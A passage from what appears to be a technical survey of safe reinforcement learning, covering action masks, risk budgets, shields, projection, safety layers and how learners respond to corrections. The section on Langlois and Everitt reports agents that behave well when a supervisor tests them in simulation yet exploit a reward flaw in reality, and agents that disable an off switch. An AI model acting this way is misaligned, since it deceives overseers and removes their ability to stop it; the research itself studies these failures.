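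The multipliers could not provide this guarantee. Without the mask, at least 96% of runs broke one or more limits under every learned method. This figure may overstate the problem, because each run had 23 separate limits. A policy that broke each limit independently in only 13% of runs would still break at least one in 96% of them. Jeong and colleagues do not report the size of the overruns.

The mask does not spread energy use over the run. Two non-learning controllers with the same mask used up their energy allowance early and left the network with no active station in about 40% of slots. For policies trained with multipliers, the figure was between 5% and 14%. The multipliers had penalized energy use from the first slot, so those policies saved some energy for later.

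### When a budget is the better tool

Budgets suit harms that vary in severity. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a walking robot incurs more cost the further its foot lands inside a hazard. A mask would need a cut-off and would treat a step just beyond it the same as a step into the middle. A budget lets the robot step slightly inside a hazard when this saves a lot of time. Designers can also adjust the limit and measure how much reward the learner loses or gains. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit from 25 to 15, PPO with a multiplier lost much more reward than it gained when they loosened the limit from 25 to 35.

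Designers can also use a budget when they lack the model that a hard guarantee requires. Krasowski and colleagues consider soft methods most promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. A learner that can train in a simulator can make its mistakes there, though the final policy's costs may be higher in the real world.

A rule that allows no risk can forbid every useful action. Carer and Abdin model engine and position errors with bell curves, which never reach zero, so every transfer has some chance of entering the 30-metre zone. A mask that removed all risky transfers would therefore remove every transfer. The fixed 5-metre margin avoids this by accepting an unspecified risk, whereas a budget requires the designers to decide how much risk to accept.

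## Working out which actions stay safe later

A legal chess move never forces the player to make an illegal one later, because the game ends when a player has no legal moves. A chess program can therefore build its mask from the current position alone. Outside games, an action that breaks no rule can still make a later violation unavoidable. To mask such an action, designers have to work out what could follow from it.

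### A braking car

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at a speed of 3, with five free cells in front of it. At each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and it then moves that many cells. The only rule is that it must not hit the wall. None of the three actions breaks the rule straight away:

| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Free cells needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
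| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the car brakes at every later step. From speed 3 it moves two cells, then one, then stops, so it needs three free cells. If the car keeps its speed now, it has only two left and will hit the wall within two more steps, whatever the learner does. A correct mask therefore permits only braking, whereas a mask that checked only the next step would permit all three actions.

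In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells. After braking, the car in the example has a speed of 2 and three free cells, so it can brake again or keep its speed, but it can't accelerate.

Most systems have no such formula, but a computer can find the safe states by elimination. It starts with every state in which the car has not crashed. It removes the states from which every action causes a crash, such as speed 3 with one free cell. Next it removes the states from which every action leads to a crash or to a state already removed, such as speed 3 with two free cells. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to remove.

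### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general method for reinforcement learners. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

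The construction has five steps:

1. Write the rule as a *safety automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when the rule is broken. For the tank, its states record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. Designers can write the rule in temporal logic, where G(level < 100) means that the level is always below 100, and software translates it.
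2. Write an abstract model of the environment, which lists the water levels that can follow each level under each valve setting. The model needs no probabilities and leaves out the heating costs, which the learner has to discover.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment picks any observation that the model allows, the system picks a valve setting, and the system loses if the automaton enters its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
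4. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, however the environment plays. To stay in this set, a state needs at least one action that works against every possible response.
5. In each state of the winning region, permit exactly those actions that keep the game inside the region whatever the environment does next.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

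The shield can mask actions before the learner chooses or filter the choice afterwards. The permitted valve settings depend on both the water level and when the valve last changed, so Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner observe the shield's state. The shield then acts like a fixed mask, so the standard convergence proof still applies.

They tested shields on a robot in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. All the reported times for computing a shield were two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also tended to learn faster, except in Seaquest, where the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In the smaller grid world, an unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the others' best score.

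These environments are simple, but the car example shows that a shield may need to observe very little. The car moved 3 pixels per step, and its shield observed only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the winning region. From any state in the region, at least one action keeps the system there for every environment response the model allows, and the shield permits only such actions. Every later state is therefore also in the region. No state in the region breaks the rule, so the system never breaks it.

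The car formula illustrates the same step. If a car at speed v has at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead and brakes, it moves v − 1 cells. That leaves at least (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 free cells, exactly the number a car needs at speed v − 1.

The proof uses neither the reward nor the learning algorithm, so it covers an untrained network as well as a trained one. It does depend on several assumptions:

- The system starts in the winning region. No shield can save a car that starts at speed 3 with two free cells.
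- The model includes everything the real environment can do. If the road is wet and the car can slide one extra cell whenever it moves, it needs five free cells to stop from speed 3 instead of three.
- The shield receives correct observations. If a sensor reports six free cells when there are five, the shield will permit the car to keep its speed, and the car will crash.
- The machine carries out the permitted action, so the brakes have to work.
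- The shield stays switched on after training and always responds in time.
- The rule expresses what the designers want, and any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Never hit the wall" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" does not, because at no point has a car that stands still definitely failed to reach it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more than the model requires. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The real environment may be less dangerous than that one, so a shield built from a coarse model can still block actions that are safe in practice.

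### Allowing some risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, even if the violation is unlikely, so it would stop the robot on the icy grid from reaching its goal. Probabilistic shields use a model with probabilities and block an action only if its risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer define an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the learner takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Their shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones.

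*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. With its factor set to 0.5, the shield permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk. At least one action is always permitted. If the safest action has zero risk, the limit is also zero, and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk.

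A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example equivalent to a route with two optional shortcuts followed by an unavoidable stretch, each with a 10% chance of an accident. The calculated risk of taking the first shortcut is 19%, which includes the unavoidable stretch but assumes that the learner will skip the second shortcut. If the learner gets through the first safely, the calculated risk of taking the second is also 19%. A shield with a 20% threshold therefore permits both, but a learner that takes both has a 27.1% chance of an accident.

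Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold. The shields do keep each action's risk within the threshold, as long as some action meets it. They guarantee the same limit on the risk of the whole run only if the threshold is zero and the run starts in a state with a risk-free action.

Heck and colleagues prove that choosing a better threshold cannot always solve the problem. Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. A classical shield does both when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

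The proof for a limit of 50% uses a coin toss that sends the learner left or right. On each side, the learner can choose a safe action or a fatal one. A policy that picks the fatal action on only one side has a risk of 50%, which is within the limit. A policy that picks it on both sides always ends in disaster. When the learner proposes the fatal action on the left, the shield has no information about what the learner would have done on the right. If the shield permits the fatal action on both sides, the policy that always picks it breaks the limit. If the shield blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

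The shield therefore has to make an assumption about the side it can't observe. Heck and colleagues first tried a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about that side. It is safe, but in their tests it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would. They also tried an optimistic shield, which assumes the best and blocks risky actions only after the learner has used up its risk allowance. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit.

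Their more useful shields are built up from a log of the agent's behaviour. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. The software then takes choices from the log one at a time and permits each one only if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. In the coin example, if the fatal action on the left comes first in the log, the shield permits it there and then blocks it on the right.

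An online version needs no log and adds permitted choices only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, then whether a run went left or right, the fatal action on that side would become permitted, and the overall risk would be 100% again.

The table shows results for an agent that ignored safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted:

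| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical | Threshold | Grown online | Grown from log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Small drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the power-management task, the threshold shield had no effect, and the risk stayed at almost 48 times the limit. On the large drone map, the same type of shield stayed within the limit and permitted more actions than the shields with a guarantee. A threshold shield can work well, but designers have to measure the risk of each agent they use it with.

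The guarantee takes some computing time. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical one. The shields built online or from a log used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states, and the researchers assumed they knew all its probabilities exactly.

### Uncertain probabilities

Engineers usually have to estimate probabilities from data. Suppose a test car brakes 100 times on a damp road and never slides. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of sliding runs from 0 to 3.6%, but a shield built on the simplest estimate, zero, would treat sliding as impossible.

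In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build such an interval for every outcome of every action. They then compute the shield as a game against an adversary that picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. For 95% confidence in the whole model, each interval has to be much more reliable than 95%, and therefore wider. With 1,000 intervals, each can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong.

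Their shield also gives the learner a risk budget to divide among the possible next states before it knows which one it will reach. In the coin example, the learner could assign a risk of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages to the 50% limit. The shield would then permit the fatal action only on the left.

In theory, this method can allow every safe policy, as long as the shield's model keeps all the relevant detail. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Heck and colleagues consider shields that receive only the history and the learner's proposed choice, while here the learner also commits in advance to how much risk it will take on each side. The software divides the budget by a simple rule, which gives up some of this flexibility.

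Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, collecting between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it whenever the researchers could build one. With few samples, though, the robust shields earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement.

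The researchers estimated safety from only 15 test episodes at a time, with three random seeds. That is too few to distinguish a 95% chance of staying safe from a 90% chance, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

The method needs a lot of data. In one version of the streaming task, the shield's model has 2,222 states and two actions, so 20,000 samples of each state-action pair come to about 89 million samples. These have to include dangerous actions, which is why the researchers used a simulator. An outcome that never occurs in the samples may still be possible, so the designers must either know which outcomes are possible or assume that each possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

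### Computing a shield in practice

In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to standard reinforcement learning software. The user supplies a model, a rule, a threshold and a function that translates the learner's observations into states of the model. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates these models automatically for small grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents.

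In one of these grids, slippery tiles had a 10% chance of pushing the agent towards lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, an opponent could catch the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. Each result is an average over five runs.

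TempestPy stores every state separately, which limits it to small problems. A model with ten variables that can each take ten values has ten billion states. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by calculating risks while the system runs, and only for states it could reach soon.

They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, the software works out the risk of each turn at the next crossing, allowing for all the moves the other snake might make. They timed 200 calculations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. An earlier group had needed about six hours to compute a complete shield that looked 10 steps ahead on a map of similar size. In 100 games after training, the shielded agent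 won 96 and an unshielded one won 54.

The calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the system must be able to wait for it safely, as a snake game can by pausing at a crossing but a car approaching a wall cannot. The shield also does not detect danger beyond its horizon. In the braking example, a shield that checked only two steps ahead would let the car keep its speed, because the crash can come as late as the third step.

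### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their safety depends on the quality of their models, and good models are hard to build. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is their method's main drawback, but consider it unavoidable because, if the safe actions depend on the state, something has to specify which actions are safe in each state.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, object to the human effort and to computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They propose that users list the unsafe actions directly, without a model. They assume that an unsafe action causes immediate failure, and the method works when it does. The braking car doesn't fit that assumption, because keeping its speed causes a crash only later. To list that action as unsafe, the user would have to do the shield's calculation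 by hand.

One reply is that a model can be crude if it errs on the side of caution. It must include everything the environment can do, but it may also include things the environment never does. Designers who don't know whether the road will be wet can assume that the car might slide at every step. On a dry road, their shield will require two more free cells than necessary at speed 3, which takes extra time but causes no crashes. MiniGridSafe also treats opponents cautiously, as if they were trying to catch the agent, even if they only follow a fixed patrol route.

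If the model leaves out a real danger, the shield permits actions that can end in a crash. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model, so an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the system, and the shield permits every action from then on. Designers would do better to treat such an observation as an alarm and switch to a backup controller.

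Calculating risks at runtime helps when the environment is large or changes, because the software can build each small model from the current situation, such as the positions of both snakes in Snake. But it still relies on the designers' assumptions about how the other snake can move, and if those are wrong, it will make the same mistake at every crossing.

Another approach is to learn the model during training. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, record each sequence of actions and observations as a path in a tree. Their software merges two points if the system responded the same way to a long enough series of actions from both. The shield can then block an action that the learner has never tried at one point if that action caused harm at a matching point. The software updates the model and the shield regularly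 during training.

At the start of training the tree is nearly empty, so the designers must decide how the shield treats untried actions. Waga and colleagues count them as safe, since otherwise the learner could not explore, but the learner then usually has to make each type of mistake at least once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead assume the worst case that their data can't rule out, which prevents those mistakes but may leave no permitted policy until there is more data.

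Learned shields reduced the number of harmful training episodes in all seven of Waga and colleagues' test environments. Compared with unshielded training, the number fell by about 77% in a car-racing simulation but by only 20% in a grid world with another robot, from an average of 6,996 to 5,623 per training run. In that grid world, the finished controllers were less safe than those trained without a shield, completing 73% of test episodes without harm compared with 80%. The researchers think the merging sometimes blocked useful actions along with harmful ones. Learning the model and updating the shield lengthened training by up to about two and a half hours.

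The proof of safety applies only once the learned model includes everything the real system can do. The method is meant for systems without a reliable model, so the designers have nothing to compare the learned model with and can't tell when the proof applies.

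## Correcting an action after the learner has chosen it

A mask requires the whole set of permitted actions before the learner chooses. Correcting the choice afterwards often takes less computation, because the system has to check only one action and, if it is unsafe, find one safe alternative. However, the learner may then choose one action but observe the consequences of another.

### A line of steering angles

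Suppose a car can steer at any angle from −30° (left) to 30° (right), but only angles from −10° to 10° are currently safe. The learner chooses 25°.

**Replacement** substitutes a safe action that has nothing to do with the learner's choice:

executed action = a if a is in A(s), otherwise ψ(s)

The function ψ is often a fallback controller, which in this case might always steer straight ahead. Another common choice, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to draw random actions until one is safe.

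**Projection** picks the safe action nearest to the learner's choice:

executed action = the b in A(s) with the smallest distance |b − a|

The car therefore steers at 10°.

For **masking**, Krasowski and colleagues use a formula that, like the ray mask, squeezes the full range into the safe one:

executed action = (a − lowest angle) × (safe width / full width) + lowest safe angle

For 25°, this gives 55 × 20/60 − 10, or 8.3°. The table compares the results for three outputs:

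| Learner's output | Fallback controller | Random replacement | Projection | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | 5° | 5° | 1.7° |
| 15° | 0° | anything from −10° to 10° | 10° | 5° |
| 25° | 0° | anything from −10° to 10° | 10° | 8.3° |

These methods also change what the learner explores. An untrained learner that picks angles uniformly makes an unsafe choice two times in three. Projection changes each of these choices to exactly −10° or 10°, the edges of the safe range, while the fallback controller replaces them all with 0°. Random replacement and the mask spread the executed actions evenly across the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often leave a smaller safe range at the next step, so a few unsafe choices in a row can leave the learner with almost no safe actions.

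Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions, which many sets of actions lack. In chess, for example, no legal move is obviously the nearest to a given illegal one. In such cases, the learner can submit a ranking of actions instead, as it does with Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, which executes the highest-ranked safe action.

### The safety layer

Projection normally requires the system to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced this to a few lines of arithmetic. Their *safety layer* watches a measured quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, that has to stay below a limit C. It predicts the next value with a model that is linear in the action:

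next value ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the present value and g(s) is how much each unit of action changes it. A small neural network estimates g(s) from the state. The layer then computes the smallest correction that brings the prediction down to the limit:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + g·a − C) / (g·g))

executed action = a − λg

Suppose the car is 0.8 metres to the right of the lane's centre, the limit is 1 metre, and the model estimates that each degree of steering adds 0.02 metres. If the learner chooses 25°, the car would end up at 1.3 metres, which is 0.3 metres too far. This gives λ = 0.3 / 0.02² = 750 and a correction of 750 × 0.02 = 15°, so the car steers at 10°. If a robot has several motors, g has one number for each, and the motors with the most influence on the measured quantity get the largest corrections.

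The formula is exact for the linear model if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an object avoiding walls, since one wall is usually the closest. They suggest combining overlapping limits into one quantity, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

The researchers trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then added the safety layer to a standard learner in four simulations. In two, the learner steered a ball by setting its velocity, and in the other two it fired a spaceship's engines. With the layer, none of the ten runs per task had a violation in the test episodes that followed each training episode. The researchers also tried penalising the learner for coming close to a wall, but a substantial share of episodes still ended in violations at all six widths they tried for the penalised zone.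 In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before they could earn a reward.

The experiments recorded no violations, but this does not prove that none can occur. The count also excludes the random episodes that supplied the model's data, which ended whenever the object broke a limit.

### Why a learned model weakens the guarantee

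If each degree of steering really adds 0.03 metres instead of 0.02, the corrected angle of 10° takes the car to 1.1 metres, past its limit. A safety margin can allow for this error. With an internal limit of 0.9 metres, the layer would set the angle to 5°, and the car would end up at 0.95 metres. Dalal and colleagues used such margins, partly because a moving object needs time to turn away. Their model predicts only one step ahead, so without a margin it would have the same problem as the mask that let the braking car keep its speed.

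The margin has to cover the model's errors on the actions the learner will eventually choose. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a common way of setting it. Their filter also uses a learned linear model, after converting the state into features that change roughly linearly. They set the margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on data from the controller that had supplied its training data. On policies that reinforcement learning then produced, the same margin covered the model's error on as few as 3% of steps in simulated quadrotor tasks.

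The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The original controller had added only tiny random changes to its actions, so the state almost entirely determined the action, and the fitting procedure couldn't separate their effects. For one of a quadrotor's four motors, it got the direction of the effect wrong. The model was accurate for the controller's usual actions but not for the new ones the learner tried. Dalal and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem. When they held one random action for a whole episode, the model's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer worked less well.

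Larger random changes in the data mostly solved the problem. For the policies least like the original controller, coverage on the 3D quadrotor rose from 17–52% to 83–98%. But low coverage doesn't always lead to violations, because the model's errors matter only when the system is close to a limit.

Kushwaha and Biron also propose a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. They freeze the trained policy and its filter, run new episodes and count the unsafe ones. If 300 independent episodes are all safe, for example, designers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of episodes are unsafe. The guarantee covers only that policy under the tested conditions. When they added their filter to 120 policies trained with other methods, 114 passed a test of this kind, compared with 78 without the filter. On simulated walking and running robots, policies with the filter still broke their speed limit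 in up to 2.4% of steps.

### Comparing the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms: soft actor-critic, a deep Q-network, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and TD3, which learns a single best action for each state. They ran training ten times for each setting. All three methods used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in the safety check could not affect the comparison.

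None of the three methods had any violations. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned the highest reward on the quadrotor and needed the fewest interventions. On the pendulum, most versions finished with almost the same reward. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the reward for each intervention improved the average results of replacement and projection.

The averages hide a good deal of variation. The table shows the mean reward of the trained quadrotor policies under three of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better:

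| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, list of actions | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

Without a penalty, each algorithm had a different best method. Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. The mask for continuous actions was also crude. It works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude many safe actions. The benchmark predates the more flexible masks that Stolz and colleagues developed in 2024.

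Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement because it performed well and is easy to build. They advise against projection unless the designers already have a suitable safety formula, because small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution. The system then needs a fallback controller.

### Why a penalty helps a hard constraint

Suppose the best steering angle is 4° and the learner keeps choosing 25°. Projection turns 25°, 20° and 15° all into 10°, so all three earn the same reward, and the learner can't tell from it that 20° is closer to the best angle than 25°. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

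A penalty on the size of the correction restores the missing information. If it is 0.01 times the square of the correction in degrees, the penalty is 2.25 points for choosing 25°, 1 point for 20° and 0.25 points for 15°. The learner's choices move towards 10°, and once they are inside the safe range, the ordinary reward can guide them to 4°.

With the correction in place, the learner gains nothing by breaking the rule, because it could get the same result by asking for 10° directly. Even a small penalty therefore favours the safe choice, whereas a penalty on its own would have to outweigh the benefit of breaking the rule. The correction also keeps the car safe while the learner is still learning to make that choice.

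This may also explain why replacement needed fewer interventions than projection. Replacing an unsafe choice with a random safe angle usually gives a worse result than the best safe angle would, so the learner does better by choosing safely, even without a penalty.

The penalty can still hinder learning when the best action lies at the edge of the safe range. A learner that explores around 10° will often choose 11° or 12°, and the penalties for those choices push it further inside the range. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four tasks with A2C, an algorithm that learns a probability distribution over actions. Returns improved considerably for a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly for a building's energy system. Returns fell slightly in a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles.

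Markgraf and colleagues also compared two ways of connecting projection to the learning algorithm. The first treats projection as part of the environment, and the second makes it the last layer of the policy and calculates gradients through it. The two produce identical updates with A2C, but with TD3 the second was often worse, and several runs failed to learn. If projection reduces a chosen angle of 25° to 10°, changing the choice to 24° still gives 10°, so the gradient through the projection is zero. The first version has a similar problem in theory, because a perfect estimate of the action's value would be flat outside the safe range. In practice, errors in the estimate can give it enough slope for learning to continue.

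With an added penalty on corrections, the second version matched or beat the first on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. When Kushwaha and Biron treated the filter as part of the environment, the flat estimate brought learning to a complete stop in 4 of 10 runs. Penalising corrections solved this.

Some designers use the penalty so that they can later remove the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both a filter and a safety term in the reward. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter, which saves onboard computation. But the constraint is no longer hard, because the robot's safety depends entirely on what the policy learned.

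*FAITH* (2026) instead keeps the filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, so that safety never competes with the task. PPO adapts to the corrections through their effect on returns. This avoids pushing the learner away from useful actions at the edge of what the filter permits, but it gives up the penalty signal that restarted Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs. A penalty therefore seems worth trying when training stalls, and it is hard to do without if the filter will later be removed.

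### What the learner learns from corrections

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study corrections with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

Without corrections, the system executes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), where π is the learner's policy. With a mask, this probability is π(a|s) renormalised over the permitted actions. It can also depend on the whole policy, for instance if a supervisor tests the policy in a simulation before letting it act.

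Their main example uses such a supervisor. The learner first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completes it honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the learner chooses reality, the supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the learner's action in reality with "abort", which earns −3. The environment switches the learner's first choice 10% of the time to make sure it sees both settings.

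Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this problem:

- **Q-learning** values reality by the best action available there, which is exploiting for 3 points. It ignores the fact that the supervisor will block this action.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the value of an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the maximum. The policy would exploit, so this also comes to 3.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the value of the action that the system actually executes. Since that is "abort", it values reality at −3 and prefers the simulation, where exploiting earns 1.
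- **Evolution strategies** try many variations of the whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward, however they achieve it.

In all 100 training runs per algorithm, the final policies were as follows. The average rewards include the 10% of switched choices:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but blocked | −2.6 |
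| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but blocked | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A policy that always completed the task honestly would score 1.8 on average. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Empirical Sarsa avoided the situation in which the supervisor intervenes, but did not learn to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best choices here despite their low scores, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

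Ignoring corrections isn't always desirable, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's corrections also ignores damage to its own control. The researchers also used two grid worlds based on ones by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the robot unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

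Whether an algorithm ignores corrections depends on which next action it uses when it estimates future rewards. Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm learns from its own current policy, but Virtual Sarsa does so and still ignores corrections.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without corrections. The proof covers learners that store a separate value for each action in each state, and it requires the system to keep executing every action in every state. A filter that always blocks unsafe actions violates this requirement, so the learner may keep wrong estimates of their value.

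### Which action to record

When the learner asks for 25° and the car steers at 10°, the training data can list either angle as the action. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learner recorded the executed action, which is why it ignored the corrections. If it had recorded the chosen action, it would have treated the correction as part of the environment. It would then have learned that drinking whisky leads to bad results, but it could also have learned that disabling an off switch increases its reward. Recording the chosen action works only if the correction depends on just the state and the policy's behaviour in that state, so it would not work for the supervisor who tests the policy in simulation.

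PPO should record the action it chose rather than the corrected action that was executed, because its update assumes that the recorded actions came from the current policy. In Krasowski and colleagues' pendulum task, continuous PPO with projection finished with an average reward of −0.06 and no interventions when it recorded chosen actions. When it recorded executed actions, the average was −1.14, and the system still had to correct 76% of actions. TD3 can learn from actions that its current policy would not choose, so which action it recorded mattered much less. On the quadrotor with random replacement, TD3 scored −0.19 with chosen actions and −0.18 with executed ones.

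The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic, the network that estimates an action's value, on the executed action, so that each result is attributed to the action that caused it. But the critic then gets no data on unsafe choices, so its estimates can't steer the policy away from them. Kushwaha and Biron found that learners with such a critic still stalled.

If the filter is permanent and the learner can't influence it, recording the chosen action and penalising corrections is a reasonable default. If the learner could evade or disable the filter, Q-learning on executed actions is safer because it gives the learner no incentive to do so. The designers must then keep the filter in place, since the policy has not learned to avoid the actions that the filter corrects.

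Some systems need to record both the action the learner chose and the corrected action that was executed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policy on chosen actions, with a penalty equal to the distance between the chosen and executed actions. It trains its model of the environment on executed actions. If the learner chose a steering angle of 25° and the car executed a different one, a model trained on the chosen angle would be wrong about how steering affects the car's path. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores both actions at every step, which takes little memory and lets the designers change later which one they train on.

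## When the rules must be learned

A simulator can usually identify the valid actions because its programmers wrote the rules. Designers who train a policy with a mask in simulation may have to run it without one on a real machine, which often can't identify valid actions.

### What a policy keeps without its mask

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained harvesting agents, the average return fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, depending on map size.

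The return falls because training with a mask never directly lowers the score of a masked action. It only raises the scores of good permitted actions above those of other permitted actions. Suppose training gives the worker's cell a logit of 3 and leaves every other cell at 0. If the mask permits only the worker and the base, the policy picks the worker 95% of the time and has little left to learn. Without the mask, the policy can pick any cell, and the worker's probability drops to 57% on the smallest map, which has 16 cells, and to 3% on the largest, which has 576.

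The real agents kept more than this. On the largest map, about a quarter of their picks were still valid, compared with one in 288 for random picks. But in Craftax, masked agents lost everything they had achieved.

### Predicting which actions are valid

Zabounidis and colleagues propose *feasibility classification* for this problem. They keep the mask during training and add a second set of outputs to the network, one per action, which learn from the simulator's labels to estimate the probability that the action is valid in the current state. After training, the agent may take any action whose estimate is above 0.5. The extra outputs share features with the policy, so training them also changes the features the policy uses. Features in states where an action is valid became less correlated with features in states where it isn't, with the correlation falling from about 0.8 to about 0.4.

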